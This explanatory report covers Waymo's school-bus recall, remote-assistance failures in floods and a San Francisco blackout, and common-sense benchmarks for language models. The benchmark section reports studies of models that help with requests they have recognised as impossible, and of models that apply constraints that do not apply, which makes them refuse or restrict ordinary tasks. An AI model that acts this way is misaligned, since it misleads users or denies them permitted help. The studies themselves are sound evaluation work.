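Waymo explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's taxis have features that keep them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. These features had existed for some time without causing this fault. Then Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users intend to do, in a release dated 20 August 2025 that reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

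After that change, a taxi could stop correctly for a school bus, then calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drive on while the stop arm was still out. When yielding to the bus conflicted with keeping out of its way, the software put keeping out of the way first. The fix reversed that priority. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, after noticing that taxis were passing buses more often. The company decided on 30 October to release the fix ahead of its normal schedule and installed it between 5 and 17 November.

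This credibly explains many of the violations, but it cannot explain all of them. Waymo reports that the behaviour appeared only with the August release and dates the first known event to 22 September, whereas Atlanta's count starts in May. The May incident must have had another cause, unless the schools or the newspaper dated it wrongly. Waymo also mentions "other enhancements" around school buses in the same update without saying what they were for, which suggests it already knew of other weaknesses.

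### A remote assistant's wrong answer

NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs the incident on 12 January 2026 from video. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The road had five lanes and no median, so traffic in both directions had to stop. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

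An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The taxi sent Waymo's remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the lane next to the taxi's. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The taxi drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

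The taxi had detected that it needed help, which is Koopman's first condition for remote help. It had also stopped, and it would have been safe if it had stayed there. The remote worker, whose common sense was supposed to make up for the software's uncertainty, gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet explained the mistake or said what the worker could see. The passing cars may have made the scene look like ordinary traffic, but that is conjecture.

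The taxi's design may also have relied too much on one worker's answer. The wrong "No" sent the taxi past a bus that was picking up children, whereas a wrong "Yes" would have made it wait needlessly for a minute or so. Because a wrong "No" is so much more dangerous, Waymo could require more evidence, such as a second worker's agreement, before a taxi moves than before it stays stopped.

### The practice session in Austin

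In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo his buses and a parking lot to test its software. Waymo brought two taxis, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. For four hours, the district's staff did whatever Waymo asked. Waymo later described the session as a joint collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions". Hafezizadeh says Waymo's taxis committed another two or three violations afterwards.

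The December violations may have come from software that had not been trained on the parking-lot recordings, so they do not show that the data failed to help. School Transportation News does not report when, or whether, Waymo trained its software on the recordings, and turning new data into a tested release takes time.

Even careful use of the data might have had little effect. Seven buses in four hours can supply many images of different lamps and stop arms, which helps if the software has trouble recognising the signals. But a parking lot has no commuters overtaking in the next lane and no children hurrying to school, so it does little to reproduce the decision that Waymo blamed for the recall. The remedy depends on which part of the system is failing, just as it depends on whether the system lacked examples or learned the wrong lesson from them.

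### Why an update may not cure the behaviour

Public documents provide good evidence that the violations had more than one cause. Waymo's update changed what a taxi did when it calculated that it was blocking a bus, so the update could not have corrected a remote worker's answer. A rule to stay stopped while a bus's signals are active also works only if the taxi detects that they are active, and the update may not have improved that detection. On 12 January, the taxi had to query a remote worker about the signals.

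Waymo's August release was meant to improve its predictions of other road users, but it also exposed a fault in existing features. Later releases could bring back a fault that an earlier one had removed. Whether this happened after November 2025 is unknown.

Three other explanations are conjecture, since nothing published by Waymo or NHTSA confirms them. A network might have learned a shortcut, such as treating a lack of visible children as a sign that the bus has finished loading. More recordings would then help only if they included many buses with their signals on and no children in view. The software may have learned to pass stopped buses from human drivers, who do so often enough for the habit to appear in driving data. Or Waymo may be balancing failures to stop against needless waits, which would block traffic behind buses whose signals are off. It isn't clear that the November remedy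 involved retraining a network, because engineers could have written the new priority as an ordinary rule.

### What would show that a fix works

The most useful measure is the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the update. In December 2025, NHTSA told Waymo to report how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. The counts from Austin and Atlanta do not include encounters, so outsiders can only compare violations per week.

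In Austin, the count of violations rose from 19 on 20 November to 24 in mid-January. That is five in about eight weeks, or 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before. But schools close for Thanksgiving and Christmas, which leaves roughly five weeks of classes. If violations occur at random at the old rate, there would be 7.5 in five weeks on average, and five or fewer about 24% of the time. In eight full weeks there would be 12 on average, and five or fewer only 2% of the time. The evidence for an improvement therefore depends heavily on whether the holiday weeks are included, and also on how many taxis were on the road, because a growing fleet meets more buses.

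A run of weeks with no violations is easier to interpret. After n such weeks, the upper 95% confidence bound on the violation rate is about 3/n per week, by the rule of three.

| School weeks in Austin without a violation | Highest weekly rate still plausible | Compared with 1.5 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | No proven improvement |
| 10 | 0.3 | One fifth |
| 20 | 0.15 | One tenth |
| 200 | 0.015 | One hundredth |

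Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which is worth taking seriously as evidence about its violation rate. Austin had about 20 school weeks between the 25 March incident and the start of the recall query, excluding the summer break. If the taxis committed no violations in that time and met school buses as often as before, their violation rate had probably fallen by at least 90%.

But citations are not a complete record of violations. Waymo lists an event on 22 September as its first, and that event led to no citation. When it filed the recall, Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, although Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then. The clean period is also weaker evidence if Waymo changed its software again during those months, or if it routed taxis away from school buses.

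If the number of encounters were known, the calculation would be more direct. Suppose the taxis had illegally passed one stopped bus in 500 before the update. To be 95% sure that the update had cut the rate at least tenfold, to below one in 5,000, Waymo would need about 15,000 encounters without a violation, or about 24,000 with one violation. The encounters would have to include difficult layouts, such as side streets and wide roads without a median, about as often as they occur in traffic. Replaying the known incidents through the new software would be a sensible first check, but passing it would be weak evidence, as it was when Uber simulated its own crash.

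NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the update has the same limitation, because the period since the update is much longer than the two months between the faulty software's wide release and its repair. In a hypothetical case with 25 violations in 13 school weeks before the update and 30 in 36 school weeks after it, most would come after the update even though the weekly rate fell by more than half. The incidents after the update are strong evidence that the remedy was incomplete, but the fact that they are the majority cannot show that the remedy had no effect.

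### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has answered criticism over school buses by pointing to its overall safety. It claims that its taxis have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The second figure matches the "twelve times fewer" in several of the company's statements, since a 92% reduction leaves about one twelfth as many crashes.

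Waymo produced these figures itself, using a human benchmark, which is an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. This estimate depends on which roads it covers and how it accounts for unreported crashes. NPR reports that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's taxis are safer than human drivers. These outside analyses are useful, but they are not a full audit of the company's data.

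Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. That distance provides substantial data for comparing injuries but little for comparing deaths, because human driving would have led to only about 1.2 deaths over the same distance at the 2016 American death rate.

Even if the crash comparison is entirely right, it is compatible with a serious failure around school buses. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 involves a stopped school bus, that a taxi is 100 times as dangerous as a human driver on that mile, and that it is ten times safer everywhere else. If human drivers are equally safe on every mile, the taxi's overall crash rate relative to theirs is

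0.9999 × 0.1 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.11.

The taxi would have 89% fewer crashes overall, and parents would still have good reason to keep it away from the bus stop.

Waymo reports that none of the violations related to the recalled fault led to a collision, so they do not appear in the crash figures. Even if none of the 25 violations first counted in Austin and Atlanta caused a collision, the rule of three implies that the collision rate for such violations could still be as high as 12%. In a separate incident in January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries.

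A fairer test of Peña's claim would compare how often Waymo's taxis and human drivers pass stopped buses. Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 violations, apparently per year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the district installed its current system. At that rate, drivers would commit about 3,700 in the 19 or so school weeks up to mid-January, so Waymo's 24 were about 0.6% of the total. Its taxis did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.6% of the traffic that met school buses. Waymo's safety board looked at human violation rates before deciding on the recall, but the recall report does not include them.

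Hafezizadeh attributes the fall in violations to fewer repeat offenders. A driver fined $300 can decide to be more careful the next morning, but fining one Waymo taxi doesn't change how the others drive until the company's engineers find the cause and release new software. A mistake in that release can reach the whole fleet.

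## Waymo in floodwater and a city power cut: rare conditions and remote help

A storm or a power cut can affect many driverless taxis at once, even when nobody has changed their software. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo taxis standing at dark traffic lights. Four months later, floodwater in San Antonio swept away a Waymo taxi. In both cities, the software generally detected the unusual condition but had trouble selecting a response. In San Francisco, it also depended on remote workers, who could not answer fast enough.

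### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the taxi detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the flood washed it into Salado Creek. Another empty Waymo taxi had become stranded in floodwater elsewhere in the city earlier that month. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

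Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, it said, on faster roads a taxi "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. The taxi did respond to the water, so this case differs somewhat from Koopman's example of a flooded road missing from the training data. More pictures of floods might not have made the taxi stop.

Perceiving water is a different task from judging whether it is safe to cross. A camera can show a sheet of water without showing how deep it is or whether the road underneath is still there. A local driver might watch another car go through first, or turn round because that creek floods every spring. Software that cannot settle the question has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, H the harm of driving into deep water, and S the harm of stopping needlessly. Stopping is the better choice when

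p × H > (1 − p) × S, which is the same as p > S / (S + H).

If driving into deep water is 100 times as harmful as a needless stop, the taxi should stop once the probability p that the water is deep exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. If it is only ten times as harmful, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%. A needless stop is more dangerous on a fast road, where another car may hit the taxi from behind. This may be why the defect concerned only faster roads, but the recall report gives no cause.

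### Keeping the taxis away from water

On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed the taxis' operational design domain as an interim remedy, using weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This did not change how the taxis judge water. Ferrell (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*, quotes the company as saying that during intense rain it was limiting the taxis' access to areas where flash floods might occur.

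The recall report, submitted on 6 May, lists the final remedy as still in development. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (23 November 2026) mentions the tighter weather limits but no finished software fix.

Restricting the domain is a sensible first response because a company can do it within hours, without solving the problem of how to judge water depth. But it protects a taxi only if the forecast and the map are right. A taxi that meets water at an unexpected time or place still has the original fault. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo later had to pause service in Atlanta because a taxi had again driven into a flooded street. It is unclear whether the new limits had overlooked that street or had failed to work there.

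On 18 November 2026, a storm in San Francisco led to the opposite mistake. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports 2.31 inches of rain in the city centre, the most for that date since 1918. Waymo had monitored the storm for hours and reduced the number of taxis on the road, but the mayor said at least five got stuck on flooded streets.

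Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) collects local reports. One taxi stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes, so other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get past. A rider elsewhere spent an hour and a half in a taxi that pulled over about ten times. These taxis stopped, as the one in San Antonio should have, but stopping was not harmless. A realistic value for S has to account for the effect on traffic behind the taxi, which may include an ambulance.

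Waymo suspended its service shortly after 11 a.m. that day, when its taxis were already blocking streets. For the next storm, it stopped at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the expected flooding. Keeping the taxis off the road is safer, but it doesn't show that they can now judge water correctly. Regulators can also restrict where the taxis drive. Less than a week before the 23 November pause, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites, and Waymo then stopped using freeways in every state.

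### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explains that its taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. A taxi may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed, then wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these checks as a precaution from the company's early days that had worked in smaller outages.

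Waymo's taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so in most cases they must have been able to recognise the signals and apply the four-way-stop rule. But a driver at a four-way stop also has to judge whether the others will give way, and at some intersections police were directing traffic. It was therefore reasonable for a taxi to request a person's help at any one intersection.

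Some traffic signals went dark as early as noon, and Waymo reports no notable trouble with them in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for remote help rose far above their usual level. Answers took longer, and some taxis waited for them at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. and began to park the taxis or call them back.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo taxis drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the taxi drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, describes "over 1500" stalled taxis, but only 829 were in the area, and they averaged nearly two stops each. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

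*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo taxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked a fire crew and seven public transit vehicles. The true numbers are probably higher, because city staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

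The backlog Waymo cited cannot explain every obstruction. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo taxi to make room for other crews, more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests.

City dispatchers also had to wait when they called Waymo's hotline for emergency services. They made 31 calls, which lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had made five calls to the same hotline and got no effective response.

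### When the whole fleet meets one rare event

When taxis need help for unrelated reasons, such as a fallen branch on one street and a parade on another, their requests arrive at a fairly steady rate, so a company can employ enough people for the average plus a margin for busy periods. A power cut disrupts this steady rate because one cause affects hundreds of taxis within hours.

A power cut that leaves taxis needing remote help can also make that help harder to reach. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage disabled cellular networks, which taxis need to reach remote workers. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, so it is unclear how much the networks contributed. The outage also affected Waymo's own facilities, so the company began returning taxis to the depot at about 3 p.m. The taxis blocked streets on a day when calls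 to the city's 911 operators were about 40% above average and calls for the fire department were 58% above average.

The 7,000 successful crossings are weaker evidence than they seem because they all took place during one blackout. If they had been independent and none had led to a crash, the rule of three would put the crash rate below about one in 2,300 crossings. But the remote workers' workload depends on the blackout, so the crossings are a sample of only one for that purpose, even though they cover many dark intersections.

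Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone may have to move one before another can leave. Remote help that treats each taxi as a separate case is poorly suited to this.

### How a surge lengthens the wait

In this invented example, ten remote workers take 30 seconds on average to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal evening, 12 requests arrive each minute at random times, and the average wait is less than a second. At 18 requests a minute, the workers are busy 90% of the time and the average wait is about 20 seconds. Above 20 a minute, the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts.

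If *a* requests arrive each minute and the workers can answer *c*, the queue after *t* minutes is about (*a* − *c*) × *t*. A new request then waits, in minutes, the length of the queue divided by *c*. Suppose 30 requests arrive each minute for 55 minutes, and the rate then returns to 12 a minute.

| Moment | Requests per minute | Taxis waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 12 | Almost none | Under 1 second |
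| 10 minutes into the surge | 30 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 30 minutes into the surge | 30 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| End of the surge (55 minutes) | 30 | 550 | 27.5 minutes |
| 30 minutes after the surge | 12 | 310 | 15.5 minutes |
| 69 minutes after the surge | 12 | Almost none | Under 1 second |

The queue takes longer to clear than it took to build up. A similar lag may help explain why the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The example leaves out two effects. A waiting taxi sends no new request, which slows the queue's growth, but the traffic jam it causes may lead other taxis to request help, which would speed that growth up.

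The variation in requests on normal evenings does not help predict such a surge. If requests are independent and average 12 a minute, a 55-minute period brings 660 requests on average, and more than 740 in only about one period in 1,000. The surge in the example brings 1,650.

With 20 workers the company would keep up, but many would have little to do on a normal evening. Halving the requests during the surge to 15 a minute would also let the original ten workers keep up, with requests waiting about four seconds on average. If the company noticed the surge early and ended it after ten minutes, the queue would clear in another 12 or 13 minutes.

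Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its taxis more context and reduces their requests for remote help. Staff also get an alert when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Sam Cooper said the company had also improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many workers it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). He also would not commit to linking the city's "avoid the area" notices to Waymo's software, a link that could keep taxis out of emergency scenes.

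With fewer requests, the software makes more decisions alone. Outsiders cannot measure how much safety this gives up without knowing how often remote workers had told a taxi to wait at a dark signal, and Waymo's filing does not include that figure.

Koopman urges companies to plan staffing for surges in requests for help, such as during a power cut, and to prepare for hurricanes and earthquakes before they experience one. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that companies would test in exercises with the city and update as their fleets grow. A useful exercise would have hundreds of taxis, real or simulated, request help within the same few minutes while emergency crews call the hotline.

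### What companies disclose about remote help

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one worker for about 43 taxis. If all 829 taxis in the San Francisco outage had asked for help at once, and 70 workers had answered only them, at an assumed 30 seconds each, the last taxi would have waited about five and a half minutes.

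About half of Waymo's remote assistance workers are in Arizona and Michigan and half are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). They give advice but do not steer the vehicles. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that only a special team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle.

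Some San Francisco supervisors objected to relying on workers overseas in an emergency. Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied at the hearing that the workers' location had made no difference in the power cut. He is probably right about the delay, because a message from abroad takes a fraction of a second and the taxis waited for minutes. That doesn't settle whether workers abroad understand local roads as well as workers nearby would.

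*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a critical report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, puts Waymo's one-way signal delay at 150 milliseconds for workers in the United States and 250 for those overseas. Other companies' averages ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but no study or federal standard has set a limit for remote advice.

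These figures leave out the time a taxi spends waiting for a free worker, which was the problem in San Francisco. Markey had asked for that time, but Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gave no figure and explained that a truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answered. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Without that rate, outsiders can't work out how large a surge in requests the workers could handle.

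From July 2026, a California law requires companies to let emergency crews reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. But a quick answer doesn't guarantee that the taxi will move. In the November storm, a rider's call went through three specialists, who needed half an hour to get her taxi to the right-hand lane.

### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman considers remote workers essential for robotaxis in general use because they supply the common sense the software lacks. He sets four conditions for this arrangement to be safe.

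The vehicle must detect when it needs remote help and request it. In San Francisco the taxis requested help, perhaps more often than necessary. The recall report on San Antonio mentions no request, even though the software had classed the water as only "potentially" impassable. That uncertainty was a good reason to stop and request help.

The remote worker must also understand the scene, which may mean reviewing what happened before the request. During the power cut, the view from one taxi at a dark signal wouldn't have shown that the whole district had lost power, although no public account of the outage blames wrong answers from remote workers. In San Antonio, a remote worker would have had as much trouble as the software judging the water's depth from a camera image, but could perhaps have checked flood warnings or looked for another route.

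Koopman's third condition is that the remote worker has enough time and control to solve the problem. The clearest failure to meet it was in San Francisco, where Waymo knows of 62 cases in which its own roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve a taxi, and two more in which emergency crews had to move one. Koopman estimates that a worker may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complex scene. At 40 mph, a taxi travels about 360 metres in 20 seconds, so the taxi in San Antonio would have had to stop before a remote worker could help.

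Finally, the company must limit the harm from workers' mistakes, because a vehicle often cannot tell that a worker's answer is wrong. Koopman recommends training, qualification and monitoring. Waymo told Markey that its software can reject a worker's suggestion, but the taxi that passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January had accepted a wrong one. There is no record of such a mistake during the flood or the power cut.

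Requiring a second worker to agree with each answer might have helped in the school bus case, but it would double the work. In the queue example, 12 requests a minute would need 24 answers, more than ten workers can give even on a normal evening. A company with limited staff would have to reserve the second check for questions where a wrong answer could injure someone.

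## Common-sense tests of language and vision-language models

Koopman wants remote workers to supply the common sense that a driverless car's software lacks. Researchers test AI models for common sense with everyday questions, unfamiliar games and rare road scenes. Language models, which learn from large collections of text, now do about as well as people on some of these tests. But they also fail on questions with an obvious answer, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Developers have begun to use vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, to choose a car's path, so the same weakness could matter in traffic.

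### Top-down reasoning

Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, argues that machine learning "fundamentally lacks" top-down reasoning, which uses knowledge and expectation to fill in what the senses miss. People combine it with bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from what the senses take in. When snow covers part of a lane marking, a driver sees the visible part and infers where the rest runs. On Cummings's account, an image classifier has learned from tens of thousands of examples which patterns of light and dark go with a label, and it has no other knowledge to use when something breaks up the pattern.

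Cummings divides driving into four levels of increasing uncertainty. Keeping a car between two lines takes skill, and stopping at a stop sign means following a rule. Recognising a stop sign half hidden by leaves takes knowledge, and deciding what to do when several signs contradict each other takes expertise. She thinks machine learning does well at the first level if the sensors are reliable, but that the upper levels depend on top-down reasoning. She considers collecting more pictures of half-hidden signs a stopgap.

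One of her examples is a driverless shuttle that stopped behind a lorry. The lorry's driver backed up slowly, expecting the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have done. The shuttle had no rule for this situation, and the lorry hit it. The shuttle also could not drive in reverse, so it could not have backed away even with a perfect understanding of the lorry driver's intentions.

Cummings extends the argument to language models in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She says they "simply cannot cope with a lack of information". By then she had worked as a senior safety adviser at NHTSA. Her advice on generative AI in the lecture slides *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI* is "Never in safety-critical systems".

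Some of the accidents she cites fit her theory badly, because the software did reason top-down but kept to an expectation that its sensors contradicted. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected lidar data that gave the right position. Uber's software in Tempe apparently made a similar mistake when it gave more weight to the goal it had assigned to Elaine Herzberg than to her sideways movement.

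The opposing view is that models learn general knowledge from text, images and video before any training for a particular task. A model that predicts the next word of a story about a dropped glass will make fewer errors if its parameters encode the fact that glass breaks on stone and often survives on carpet. It might then apply that fact to a scene absent from its training examples.

Cummings makes two claims. The first is about what the method can ever do, and a few clear successes on unfamiliar problems would count heavily against that claim. The second is a practical warning against relying on the method where people can get hurt. The warning could be right even if the first claim is wrong, because it requires only that failures remain too frequent or too hard to predict.

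### Winograd schemas

In 2012, Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test made of paired sentences, which they named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In the well-known sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the word "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't show what "it" refers to in either sentence, so the reader has to know something about putting things into containers.

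By 2019, a model from the Allen Institute for AI answered about 90% of the original questions correctly, close to human accuracy. Once strong models all scored near the top, the test was no longer useful for comparing them. Few researchers took the scores as proof of common sense, because a model can answer some of the questions from associations between words, and the sentences had been on the internet for years.

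In TechTarget's *How common is commonsense AI?*, Ron Brachman retells another example from his co-author Levesque, in which a squirrel comes to the side of the road holding a thimble. No driver has seen this before or will see it again, but any driver would know it is harmless and drive on. Brachman adds that although each such event may happen once in a lifetime, people meet events of this kind almost every day. A car that braked hard for the squirrel would lack common sense as much as one that drove past a worker's stop sign.

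### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) relates the mistake to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. In the form that matters here, the problem is to pick out the few relevant facts from countless unstated ones. The relevant fact here is that the car has to be at the car wash.

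In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model on behalf of Opper, a company that provides access to many models through one service. On a single try, 11 models answered that he should drive. When he asked each model ten times, only five gave that answer every time, and 33 never did. Sonar's first answer was correct, but its stated reason was that walking burns calories and producing food pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. On the next ten tries, it gave the same reason but concluded that he should walk.

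Wunderlich also had a survey company ask 10,000 people the same question, making them choose between "drive" and "walk". 71.5% chose to drive, far fewer than he had expected and about the same as GPT-5's seven out of ten. Some of those who chose to walk presumably tapped a button without thinking, but the result is still a reason not to assume that everyone gets such questions right.

The five perfect records are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that fails 26% of the time would still get all ten answers right in about one of every 20 sets of ten. Accuracy also depends on the wording around the question. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a ten-line set of instructions produced the right answer every time, but accuracy fell to between 0 and 30% when the same instructions were part of a 60-line prompt written for a commercial product.

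*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions of this sort in 20 categories. In one question, the internet connection is down and the user asks whether to google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, gave the right answer 80.3% of the time, but answered only 74.0% of the questions correctly on every run. Tang reports ten runs per question but also 300 answers per model, which works out at three runs per question. If three is correct, the models are probably less consistent than the 74.0% figure suggests, because it is easier to be right three times in a row than ten. Tang had no formal human baseline.

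### Taking the constraint away

A model may recommend driving to the car wash because the car needs to be there, or because it recommends driving whatever the errand. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish these explanations by also testing a version in which the hidden constraint does not apply, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that took account of the car should now recommend walking, while one that always recommends driving will not change its answer.

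They first examined seven models whose internal probabilities anyone can read, and varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The models leaned further towards driving as the distance grew, just as they did for a trip to a coffee shop, so the need to bring the car did not by itself decide their answers. It added a roughly constant push towards driving. Six models preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving at between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh correctly chose driving at every distance, but mainly because it had little tendency to choose walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

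For a broader test, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a few words at most. In one, changing "couch" to "lamp" turns something too heavy to carry into something a person can take on foot. Let A be the share of answers that respect the constraint when it applies, and R the share that choose the same action when it doesn't. Their measure of selectivity is

S = A − R.

A model that always recommends driving gets A = 1 and R = 1, so its selectivity is zero even though it would get full marks on a test containing only car-wash questions.

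| | Respects the constraint when it applies (A) | Behaves as if it applied when it doesn't (R) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Li and colleagues tested ten models, in the versions available in July 2026. All ten were more likely to apply a constraint that wasn't there than to miss a real one. Nine were less selective than the human raters, but the comparison favours the raters because the researchers kept only scenarios on which most raters agreed. Car-wash questions, where an object has to be at the destination, were still the hardest. On these questions the models respected the constraint 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other type. When asked whether to walk across the street to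 have new tyres fitted to a car, they chose to drive in only 46% of answers on average.

For a robotaxi, the two errors would be driving past a school bus when it should stop, and waiting behind an empty one that has its lights off. If a company tests only the dangerous version, a car that stops for every bus can get a perfect score, and the company will discover the second error when the car holds up traffic.

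### Whether the knowledge is missing

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) think the models have the relevant knowledge but don't use it. They wrote 1,145 requests that ask for a plan or a calculation but rest on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the impossibility and declined in 54.8% of cases. Eight of the 12 did so in less than 30%. The more numbers a request contained, the more often the models started calculating.

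Wu and colleagues had an AI system rewrite each request until another model failed on it, and kept the requests that caused a failure. These percentages therefore don't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

Wu and colleagues' most interesting finding is that models often mention the problem and then help anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of its answers. They say that it complied 86.2% of the time after recognising the trap, but they leave out the answers in which it recognised the trap and refused. With those included, the figure is about 56%, which is still high enough to be a serious fault in an adviser.

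They then went back to cases of this kind from four models and asked about the impossible step without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the answers were correct, which is good evidence that the models had the knowledge in those cases. This is unsurprising, because each model had already mentioned the problem in its original answer. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the test for answers that never mentioned the problem, where the knowledge may have been missing.

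They also report that a short instruction to check first whether a task is feasible substantially improved the results of both models they tried it on. Li and colleagues found such instructions much less helpful. They tried three of them on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity, by 0.04. When told to list the necessary conditions, GPT-5.4 missed constraints about as often as before but applied imaginary ones more often.

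The two results can be reconciled because every request in Wu and colleagues' test contains an impossibility, so a model that treated every request as suspect would score higher. Only a test that includes ordinary requests can show whether the instruction improved the model's judgement or just made it refuse more. Until someone tests the same instruction on both kinds of request, Li and colleagues' result is safer to rely on.

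### SimpleBench and the human baseline

SimpleBench, one of the better-known current tests of everyday reasoning, has over 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social behaviour, along with some trick questions. Freethink reports that models typically have little sense of how long things take and do not reliably understand that objects fall off a plate when nothing holds them in place. The makers keep most of the questions private so that models can't memorise them.

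Scores on SimpleBench have risen quickly. The November 2025 version of SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* listed OpenAI's o1-preview at 41.7% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview in first place at 76.4%. By November 2026, the top score on SimpleBench was 81.9%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable, unchanged since June. The human baseline is 83.7%.

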